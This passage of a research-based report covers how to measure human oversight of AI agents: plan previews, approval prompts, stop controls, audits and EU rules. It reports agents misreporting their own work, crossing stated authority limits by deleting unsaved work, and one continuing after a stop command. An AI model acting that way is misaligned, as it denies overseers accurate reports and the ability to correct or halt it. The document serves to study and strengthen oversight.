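Suppose an agent that tidies folders would take 100 wrong actions over many tasks without a plan preview. With the preview, its plans reveal 50 of them, people correct 30 of those, and the agent follows 27 of the corrections, so the preview prevents 27% of the errors. If people corrected all 50 and the agent still followed 90% of corrections, that would rise only to 45%. The other half of the errors never appear in a plan. For example, a plan can list "remove duplicates" without showing that the agent will overwrite a file that happens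 to have the same name.

Magentic-UI, the web agent from the trace studies, lets users edit its plan and requires their approval before irreversible actions. Neither feature prevented the incomplete recipe lists in the first of those studies, because scrolling down a page is too small a step to appear in most plans and too harmless to trigger an approval prompt.

Taking part in planning may not help people judge the agent either. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, He and colleagues found that involving users in planning everyday tasks with language-model agents does not support appropriate trust, which means accepting correct work and rejecting incorrect work. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) add in *Assistant or Actor?* that users in the same study easily misjudged agents whose plans looked plausible but contained subtle errors. One possible explanation is that people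 who have just approved a sensible plan feel they have already done their checking. Experimenters could test this by letting only one of two groups edit a plan, giving both groups the same finished version, and then planting errors in the execution.

### Fewer problems or better corrections

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants working on live websites. It defined each strategy by how the person and agent divide the work and how closely the person stays involved, whereas earlier studies had mostly tested single interface features.

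The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people were exposed to problematic actions than how well they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at intervening. No strategy received the best participant ratings on every measure, and the clearest differences were in trust, where they depended on the context. Participants' comments suggested that, besides the right controls, they needed to recognise when their judgement was required while the agent was working.

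An invented example shows why exposure and correction need separate measures.

| Per 100 tasks | Watching only | Reviewing a plan first | Watching with clearer warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic actions | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Corrected in time | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Correction rate | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Left uncorrected | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Plan review and clearer warnings both halve the number of uncorrected actions, but a company that counted successful interventions would rank plan review last. If websites began to trick the agent in ways no plan anticipated, adding 20 problematic actions per 100 tasks, the total left uncorrected would be 20 with plan review and 15 with clearer warnings.

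Correction rates can mislead too, because planning may remove the easy errors first. Suppose that 20 of the 40 problematic actions are obvious and 20 are subtle, and that people correct 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. They correct 20 in all, or 50%. If planning prevents 15 of the obvious ones, people correct 8 of the remaining 25, or 32%. The overall rate falls even though people correct the same share of each kind as before. Experimenters can avoid this by planting the same problematic actions during execution under every strategy.

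It's also unclear why planning reduced exposure. People may have improved the plans, or the agents may have worked better because they had a plan to follow. Adding a group in which the agent writes a plan that nobody sees would separate these explanations.

### An email sent without a preview

Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates use the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it from a test account without showing it to the student first. Students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four. All 20 mentioned the lack of a confirmation as a risk, although most thought the email was adequate or good.

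The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that users regret an action they would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought the agent should have waited for a review. Comparing the agent's actions with the student's instructions would show no error.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students reacted more to an action being irreversible and visible to someone else than to high stakes. The highest-stakes task, checking an assignment before submission, produced the lowest demand for approval. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and checked for missing materials, so the student could still verify its answer before acting. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways.

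Of the 20 students, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts when asked what safeguards they wanted. Their answers are a reason to build these features but don't show that the features work. None of the students tried a version with a preview, so nobody knows how many bad emails they would have stopped with one. They could all feel less regret with a preview and still miss most errors.

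The paper argues that confirmation before an action is more effective than supervision afterwards. It cites a study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in AI-generated analyses despite a warning. But people who miss a flaw in finished work could just as easily miss it in a preview. The stronger argument for asking first is that nobody can unsend an email. To test whether a preview helps, experimenters could show it to a random half of users, address some emails to the wrong person, and count how many of those emails each group stops. They should measure regret separately.

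### How people read approval prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from their agents, then surveyed 115 more. The 107 who answered the permission questions could choose several answers.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file the request names | 31.8% |
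| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Fewer than half of respondents said they read requests carefully, and the true share may be lower because people tend to overstate their diligence. Salerno and colleagues suspect the reported share who have become less careful is too low for the same reason. They recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. People outside software may also read prompts quite differently.

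The interviews help explain the skimming. One practitioner found it exhausting to read and approve each request. Another said prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third thought less about requests inside a sandbox, relying on the sandbox to limit any damage.

One interviewee approved a request, and the agent then did something they did not expect. A trial should therefore compare each approved action with the wording of its prompt. If the prompt accurately described a harmful action, the reader made the mistake and needs a reason to read more carefully. If the prompt described a different action, reading more carefully would not have helped.

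Letting users write their own rules in advance might reduce how often they must respond to prompts, but these rules blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automatic review by a model in the experiment on permission policies that Salerno and colleagues summarise. In that experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. The rules may have made so little difference partly because participants set most of them to "ask", which sent the decision back to a prompt.

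### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Salerno and colleagues illustrate approval fatigue with an earlier report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Like a low override rate, this approval rate could result from careless review or from careful review of a good agent, as two invented cases show.

| Per 1,000 prompts | Good agent, careful users | Poor agent, careless users |
|---|---|---|
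| Wrong actions proposed | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong actions rejected | 48 | 55 |
| Correct actions rejected | 22 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong actions approved | 2 | 145 |
| Share of wrong actions approved | 4% | 72.5% |

The approval rate limits how many wrong actions users could have caught. Users who approve 930 of 1,000 requests reject only 70, so if the agent proposed more than 70 wrong actions, they approved some of them. To know whether it did, a company needs an independent estimate of how often the agent proposes wrong actions, which it can get by having reviewers judge a random sample of requests without seeing what the user decided. To measure directly what share of wrong requests users approve, the company could plant known wrong requests in a test system.

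An approval rate also covers only the actions that produce a prompt. Users who switch to full auto-approval, as many experienced Claude Code users do, are no longer counted. If the users who approve most readily switch first, the approval rate could fall even as fewer people review anything.

### How extra prompts dilute attention

Suppose a person has the patience to read 30 prompts carefully each day and glances at the rest. A careful reading catches 80% of wrong actions and a glance catches 10%. The agent proposes ten wrong actions a day, and the person can't tell in advance which prompts contain them. If n is the number of prompts, and is at least 30, then

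catch rate = (30/n) × 80% + (1 − 30/n) × 10%

| Prompts per day | Read carefully | Wrong actions rejected | Wrong actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 30% | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 300 | 10% | 1.7 | 8.3 |

The person with 300 prompts makes ten times as many decisions as the person with 30 but stops about a fifth as many wrong actions. Real attention probably fades gradually instead of running out at the thirty-first prompt. People can also stop more wrong actions than this if they recognise risky requests at a glance, as most of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed try to do. A trial can test for dilution by planting the same wrong actions among different numbers of harmless requests.

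*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also treats approval as a problem of allocating the limited attention of a reviewer who tires. It argues that referring too many actions to a person can make an agent less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests and hiding a harmful one among them, so the software that determines when to request approval also has to limit how often it does so.

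Another way to reduce the number of decisions is batch review, which Mitchell and colleagues include in their inventory of oversight methods. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together, so the person can judge related actions side by side. This suits edits to a draft, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent. Some users may also dislike long waits between checks. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. This finding is again about preference and doesn't show which arrangement stops more errors.

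### Asking only before irreversible actions

If attention is scarce, it makes sense to reserve approval prompts for actions nobody can undo. These appear to be rare, making up 0.8% of the tool calls that Anthropic examined and 0.3% of those in the SWE-chat collection of coding sessions. An agent that asked only before such actions would ask between three and eight times per 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to read every request. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* similarly suggests that a log and a check afterwards may be enough for low-risk navigation, while high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. The paper also advises that agents prefer reversible steps, such as saving a draft or using a recycle bin, which would leave fewer actions to ask about.

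Asking for approval only for risky actions depends on rating the risk correctly, because a wrong action rated as safe gets no review. Suppose the agent in the last example takes 300 actions a day but asks about only the 30 that its software rates as risky. Any wrong action among the other 270 would go ahead without approval.

| Wrong actions among the 30 prompts, out of 10 | Rejected | Take effect |
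|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

When the agent asked about all 300 actions, 8.3 wrong ones took effect. Selective prompts therefore let fewer wrong actions through in this example if the software flags more than about a fifth of them. But that comparison counts all errors equally. If the software tends to miss the most harmful errors, selective prompts could cause more harm even if fewer errors take effect.

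Software can misjudge risk in several ways. The 0.3% figure for SWE-chat counts only commands that match known patterns, so it may leave out a script that deletes files by another route. An agent may also misunderstand its own action. One reportedly deleted a folder of family photographs that it had assumed was empty. A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody notices it in time.

People also disagree about what counts as risky. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files than other permissions, and 23.4% said they would never grant it. A company that prompts for only some actions should have reviewers audit a sample of the others, because the approval log doesn't record them.

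### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A stop control depends on people noticing trouble while the agent works. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using 16 websites they built. Each site had one dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it. They let the video play to approve its actions and skipped ahead to reject them.

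Participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised Operator, averaged over the 16 patterns. The largest gain was on harmful default settings, from 33% to 80%. The paper says supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but according to its published rates, avoidance rose in ten, stayed the same in four and fell in two. Each rate is based on only about 11 people, so one person could shift it by about nine percentage points.

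These results compare people who had an agent with people who didn't. Measuring the effect of oversight requires comparing a supervised agent with the same agent left alone. Tang and colleagues had already run Operator without a supervisor, and it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations. On the other five, it stopped to ask the user. Separating the later results for those 11 manipulations from the results for the other five suggests how much the supervisors contributed.

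| Average share of manipulations avoided | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 patterns that Operator avoided unaided | 90% | 98% |
| 5 patterns where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

The supervisors had little to correct on the first 11 patterns. On the other five, where the outcome depended on a human decision, they failed to stop the manipulation almost half the time.

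Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when they supervised, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had chosen. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

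Much of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They avoided the manipulation, sometimes without recognising it, but they also gave up the purchase or subscription they wanted. Since every website contained a dark pattern, the study could not measure how often people would end a safe task. A fuller trial would add websites without dark patterns and report the share of tasks completed without harm. Tang and colleagues recommend a similar measure for agents, which counts only completed tasks in which the manipulation failed.

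### Timing the stop

A live agent may carry on after a stop command, as OpenClaw did when it was deleting a Meta researcher's emails, whereas skipping a recording ends it at once. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents when necessary. Stop controls therefore need their own test, which measures the time from the stop command to the agent's last action. Testers should send stop commands at random moments, including while the agent is running a long command and while several agents are working in parallel.

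An average halting time can hide the most harmful failures. Suppose an agent deletes one file per second, and testers stop it 100 times. It halts after one second in 95 tests and after a minute in the other five. The median is one second and the average is about four, but the five slow stops account for 300 of the 395 files deleted after the stop command. Testers should report the median, the slowest times and the number of actions the agent completed after the command.

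Testers also need many trials before they can call a control reliable. If it works in all n trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Thirty successful stops with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300.

Finally, stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause problems. An agent might have to rename 200 files and then update the index. If someone stops it halfway through the renaming, the index will list 100 files under their old names, and colleagues may conclude that those files are gone. After each test stop, someone should inspect the folder and record how long it takes to finish the job or undo the changes.

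## How to measure harm once an agent is in use

A seeded-error trial measures how well people catch planted mistakes during an hour or two of checking. Agents make errors less often at work than in the trial, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Supervisors could also catch more errors at work because a lost contract matters more than a lost test file, or fewer because they are also answering the phone. A company therefore can't estimate its workplace catch rate by adjusting the trial result by a fixed percentage.

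Habits are even harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Wang and colleagues, who built the taxonomy of 695 incidents, list months of uneventful operation among the safeguards that people wrongly rely on. People supervise less because the system has worked as expected, and permissions remain after the reasons for granting them have gone. A short trial ends before either can happen. People may read a new trace closely in the first week and only glance at it by the sixth month, so a company has to keep measuring harm in ordinary use.

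### Auditing the actions nobody overrode

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions in a month and people override 2,000 of them. The mistakes nobody caught are among the other 98,000, which are too many to check. The company can estimate their number from a random sample:

1. Save every action along with the request behind it, the permissions in force, and the state of the affected files or accounts before and after.
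2. Draw 1,000 of the 98,000 actions at random.
3. Have reviewers judge whether each action was wrong. If the records don't settle whether the person would have approved it, ask them.
4. Don't tell the reviewers which display the person was using. Reviewers who expect the new trace to help may give its users the benefit of the doubt.
5. Multiply the share of wrong actions in the sample by 98,000.

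If the reviewers find 15 wrong actions, the share is 1.5%, which implies about 1,470 uncaught errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 890 to 2,410.

The company can also have reviewers judge the 2,000 overrides. Suppose they find that 1,200 stopped a wrong action in time and 800 stopped a correct one. The agents would then have made about 2,670 errors in total, and people would have caught 45% of them, or between 33% and 57% given the uncertainty in the audit. A catch rate of 60% in a laboratory trial would suggest that people catch fewer mistakes at work, but the two results might still agree, because a trial with 95 seeded errors has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

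The interval allows for the luck of the draw but not for mistakes by the reviewers. These matter a great deal when wrong actions are rare, because even a low false-alarm rate applies to nearly the whole sample. If reviewers recognise a share a of the wrong actions and wrongly condemn a share b of the correct ones, then

true share wrong = (observed share − b) ÷ (a − b)

If a is 80% and b is 1%, an observed share of 1.5% means a true share of about 0.63%, or 620 uncaught errors instead of 1,470. A second reviewer can check the 15 flagged actions in an afternoon and remove most false alarms. The company can mix known errors into the sample to find out how many wrong actions the reviewers miss.

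A language model could judge far more actions than people can, but it may be too lenient. The automated judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested missed 59% of agents' unsupported claims. A model that missed the same share of wrong actions would find about 6 of the 15, so the company would estimate fewer than 600 uncaught errors.

Sampling actions one at a time also misses some failures. An email the agent should have sent but didn't is not among the 98,000 actions, and an action can look reasonable until someone reads the twenty that follow it. The company therefore needs a second sample made up of whole tasks, in which reviewers compare what the person asked for with the result.

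### Checking more of the irreversible actions

Suppose 300 of the 98,000 actions were irreversible, about the same proportion as in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. A random sample of 1,000 actions would include about three of them. Even if one in ten irreversible actions were wrong, reviewers would find none of the wrong ones in nearly three out of four such samples.

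The company can instead divide the actions into two groups and sample the irreversible ones much more heavily.

| | Irreversible | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions nobody overrode | 300 | 97,700 | 98,000 |
| Actions audited | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Found wrong | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Share wrong | 10% | 1.5% | |
| Estimated uncaught errors | 30 | 1,466 | 1,496 |

Uncaught errors have to be estimated separately for each group and then added up, because each audited irreversible action represents 1.5 actions and each other audited action represents about 122. Ignoring these weights would mean dividing 32 by 1,000 and applying the resulting 3.2% to all 98,000 actions, which gives 3,136 uncaught errors, more than twice the correct estimate.

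The same weights apply to losses. If an irreversible error costs $500 on average and any other error $5, the 30 irreversible errors cost $15,000 and the other 1,466 cost $7,330. The irreversible errors are 2% of the uncaught errors but account for two thirds of the loss. A company with just 300 irreversible actions could audit them all. It should still sample its other actions, because some of those may also be irreversible.

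### Finding out whether a feature caused the change

Suppose the company introduces a clearer trace in April, and the next audit finds fewer uncaught errors. The trace may have caused the drop, but the agent's developer may also have released a better model that month, and the staff have had another month to learn what the agent gets wrong. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these effects.

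Giving the trace to a randomly chosen half of users separates its effect from those of model updates and extra experience, which affect both halves equally. When colleagues work in the same folders, it is better to assign whole teams, because someone with the trace may warn a colleague without it and make the trace look less useful than it is.

A company that wants everyone to have the trace can stagger the release, choosing at random which teams get it first. The teams still waiting serve as the comparison group, as in this invented example.

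| Uncaught errors per 1,000 tasks | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that got the trace in April | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Teams still waiting | 20 | 15 | −5 |

Errors fell by five among teams without the new trace, so the trace accounts for only three of the eight fewer errors among teams that had it. If every team had received the trace in April, the company would have credited it with all eight. The company can't make this comparison once every team has the trace. If it wants to know whether the benefit lasts after the novelty wears off, a few teams should wait several months to receive it.

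The company should compare everyone who was offered the trace, including people who never opened it, with everyone who was not offered it, because people who choose to read traces are probably more careful to begin with.

Such experiments require large audits because uncaught errors are rare. The sample-size formula for seeded-error trials gives about 3,100 audited actions per group to detect a fall in the share of wrong actions from 1.5% to 0.75%, and about 7,700 to detect a fall to 1%. At two minutes per action, reviewers would need more than 500 hours to judge both groups in the second case. One option that takes less reviewer time is to plant wrong requests among real approval prompts, with software that blocks them whatever the user answers. Staff should know about these tests, though this may make them more suspicious of every prompt.

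### When better information leads to riskier delegation

People who can see what an agent is doing may trust it with more tasks. In the next example, a clearer trace halves the average harm per task, for both low-risk and high-risk tasks. Users feel better informed and hand over 250 high-risk tasks that they used to do themselves.

| | Before the trace | After the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks | 900 | 900 |
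| Average harm per low-risk task | $2 | $1 |
| High-risk tasks | 100 | 350 |
| Average harm per high-risk task | $20 | $10 |
| Total harm | $3,800 | $4,400 |
| Harm per task | $3.80 | $3.52 |

Harm per task falls by 7%, while total harm from the agent rises by 16%. Both figures are correct, so a company could make the trace look like a success or a failure by choosing which one to publish.

People make mistakes too, so to judge whether they are worse off, the company also has to know how much harm they caused when they did the extra 250 tasks by hand. The agent's total harm rose by $600, or $2.40 for each extra task. If doing such a task by hand used to cause more than $2.40 of harm on average, total harm has fallen. If it caused less, total harm has risen even though the trace made the agent's tasks safer, and the company is worse off before counting the hours people saved.

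Random assignment does not remove this effect, because the trace itself causes the extra delegation. In an experiment, the company should therefore compare total harm per user, from both delegated tasks and tasks users still do themselves. It should also report harm separately for each risk level and count how many tasks of each kind users delegate. Nobody knows how large the effect is in practice. The trials of traces described earlier gave participants fixed tasks, so they could not have detected it.

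### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

Audits and field experiments are expensive, but many organisations already have logs of what people said to their agents. The largest study of such logs so far, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Developers had exported 14,789 of these sessions to public repositories using a tool called SpecStory, and the other 5,785 came from SWE-chat.

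The researchers looked for "misalignment", which they defined as a breakdown between developer and agent that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or objected. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, in three passes:

1. The model read each session as a whole and listed the breakdowns, quoting the messages that showed them. This produced 29,896 records.
2. It then checked whether the quotations supported each record, and discarded almost half. In some, the developer had never expressed any dissatisfaction. In others, the model had blamed the agent on the basis of files missing from the log.
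3. It labelled the remaining 16,118 episodes by form, cause, cost and resolution.

Two experts read 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine. Most often, in 38% of episodes, the agent violated a constraint the developer had stated. In 23%, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a deployment had succeeded.

| Cost of the episode | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
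| Effort or trust only | 90.50% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% |
| Not visible in the log | 0.91% |
| None | 0.08% |

Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of them, the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent, for example, rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. Nine of the 11 affected the whole project or systems outside it.

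The number 11 is very uncertain, because the model's severity labels matched the experts' labels in only 64% of the cases the experts checked. If the model put one in a thousand of the other episodes into too mild a category, the true number would be about 27. Lost effort also adds up. The study did not measure how long corrections took, but if each of the roughly 14,600 episodes in the first row took a developer five minutes to correct, the lost time would total about 1,200 hours.

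Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) had a resolution visible in the log. In 1,376 of these (91.49%), the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Developers took over in 83, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 45. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers bear the burden of agents' mistakes as they happen, and that this protection will weaken as agents work for longer without anyone watching.

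The conclusion is plausible, but the 91.49% is weak evidence for it. The study included an episode only if a developer had objected or corrected something. It therefore missed any mistake that an agent noticed and repaired before anyone complained, which almost guarantees a low share of self-correction. The percentage is also a poor measure of how often people succeed in getting mistakes fixed, since the outcome of the other nine tenths is unknown.

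The study also compared agents built into code editors with agents that developers run from a command line, often for broader tasks. Command-line agents had 0.051 episodes per user message, compared with 0.132 for editor agents. When damage occurred, it affected external systems in 7.8% of command-line cases and 1.6% of editor cases. This fits the idea that broader delegation leads to fewer but more far-reaching failures. However, the two groups used different agents for different work, and command-line users may have objected less often because they saw less.

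Misalignments cluster within repositories, which affects how many actions a field experiment needs to audit. After a session with a misalignment, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one, a correlation of about 0.18 between neighbouring sessions. If a company audited five actions per project and errors clustered just as strongly, it would need about 5,300 actions per group instead of 3,100.

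### What session logs cannot show

A session log contains the mistakes that people noticed and mentioned. Tang and colleagues exclude cases where a developer silently rejected the agent's work or corrected the code by hand, because these leave no trace in the log. Developers usually have to tell an agent that it has broken a rule, but they may fix a small bug themselves, so the logs probably overstate how common rule-breaking is relative to bugs.

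The log also omits mistakes that nobody noticed and any harm that appeared after the session ended or affected someone outside it. Even for failures in the log, the model could not determine the cause in 27% of episodes. Tang and colleagues suggest saving snapshots of the project's state alongside the conversation, which auditors could also check. Their sample includes only developers who chose to make their sessions public, and it leaves out private projects.

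These gaps make complaint counts a poor measure of how well a transparency feature works. A clearer trace can raise the count by helping people notice more mistakes, just as it can raise override rates.

The trend over time is just as hard to interpret. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment per user message fell by an average of 0.00026 a day, or about 0.024 over three months. A company that launched a new trace during that period and saw complaints fall might have seen the same fall without it. Tang and colleagues warn that the trend mixes the effects of improving models and a growing share of command-line sessions.

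### What to record about each incident

Public incident repositories cover severe failures that rarely appear in session logs, but they omit much of the information needed to evaluate oversight. According to Wang and colleagues, neither the AIAAIC Repository nor the AI Incident Database records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether the outcome could be undone, or who was harmed. News reports sometimes contain these details, but someone has to extract them case by case.

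Wang and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks fix the user's role in advance, so these tests cannot show how outcomes differ when users are told more, can stop the agent earlier or can reverse its actions.

Wang, Wen and colleagues kept a much fuller record for their research. They traced errors through 95 failed runs and filled in 38 fields for each, covering where the error began, what evidence contradicted it, who responded and whether the response worked. Every field that names a step must point to a specific place in the log so that another reader can check it. In a trial on 20 runs, they found 14 points where the categories did not fit what had happened, so a company has good reason to test its own form before relying on it.

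Few employees will fill in 38 fields after an incident. The nine below would be enough to calculate most of the measures described so far. The entries continue the example of the agent that deletes "budget-old" while tidying a shared folder.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What the person asked for and allowed | "Tidy the folder"; nothing said about deletion |
| Versions of the model, display and permissions | April model, new trace, full access to the folder |
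| The wrong action or omission, with its place in the log | Deleted "budget-old", action 41 |
| Last human input, and any checkpoint after it | 40 actions earlier; no approval prompt |
| What the user was told, and when | Deletion in the trace at 10:00, missing from the self-report |
| Last moment a stop or reversal could have worked | 18:00, when the trash empties |
| When someone noticed, and when their intervention took hold | 16:00 and 16:12 |
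| What was undone, and who checked | File back by 16:30; a colleague opened it |
| Who bore which loss | The user, 30 minutes |

The company can use the versions to compare displays, and the times to check whether an intervention came too late. It should also record whether a user, an outsider or an auditor found the mistake. Otherwise, the agent will appear to make more mistakes whenever the number of audits rises.

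### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules on oversight, logging and incident reporting that apply only to AI systems it classes as "high-risk". Under the Act as adopted, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. The systems must log events automatically, and both providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them.

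The rules on oversight and logs are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to two fixed dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are products, or safety components of products, under other EU laws, such as medical devices and lifts

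It is less clear when providers must start reporting serious incidents. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for every part of the Act without its own date. The article on incident reports is one of these parts. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is doubtful whether providers have to report anything before then.

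Many agents will never fall under these rules. An agent that tidies shared folders is not in a listed area, but one that screens job applicants probably is. Adding an approval prompt would not by itself exempt the second agent. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if a human is involved in the decision. The Commission had not issued the final guidelines by 20 November 2026. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

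One transparency duty, in force since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It doesn't cover what the system has done, such as which files it has deleted.

Even when the high-risk rules apply, they will supply only part of the data needed to measure harm. An auditor could sample actions from the logs. The Act also requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform after release, but not to estimate how many wrong actions human overseers missed. Incident reports will cover deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A $31 grocery order or a lost spreadsheet is far below that threshold, as is almost everything in the 20,574 coding sessions.
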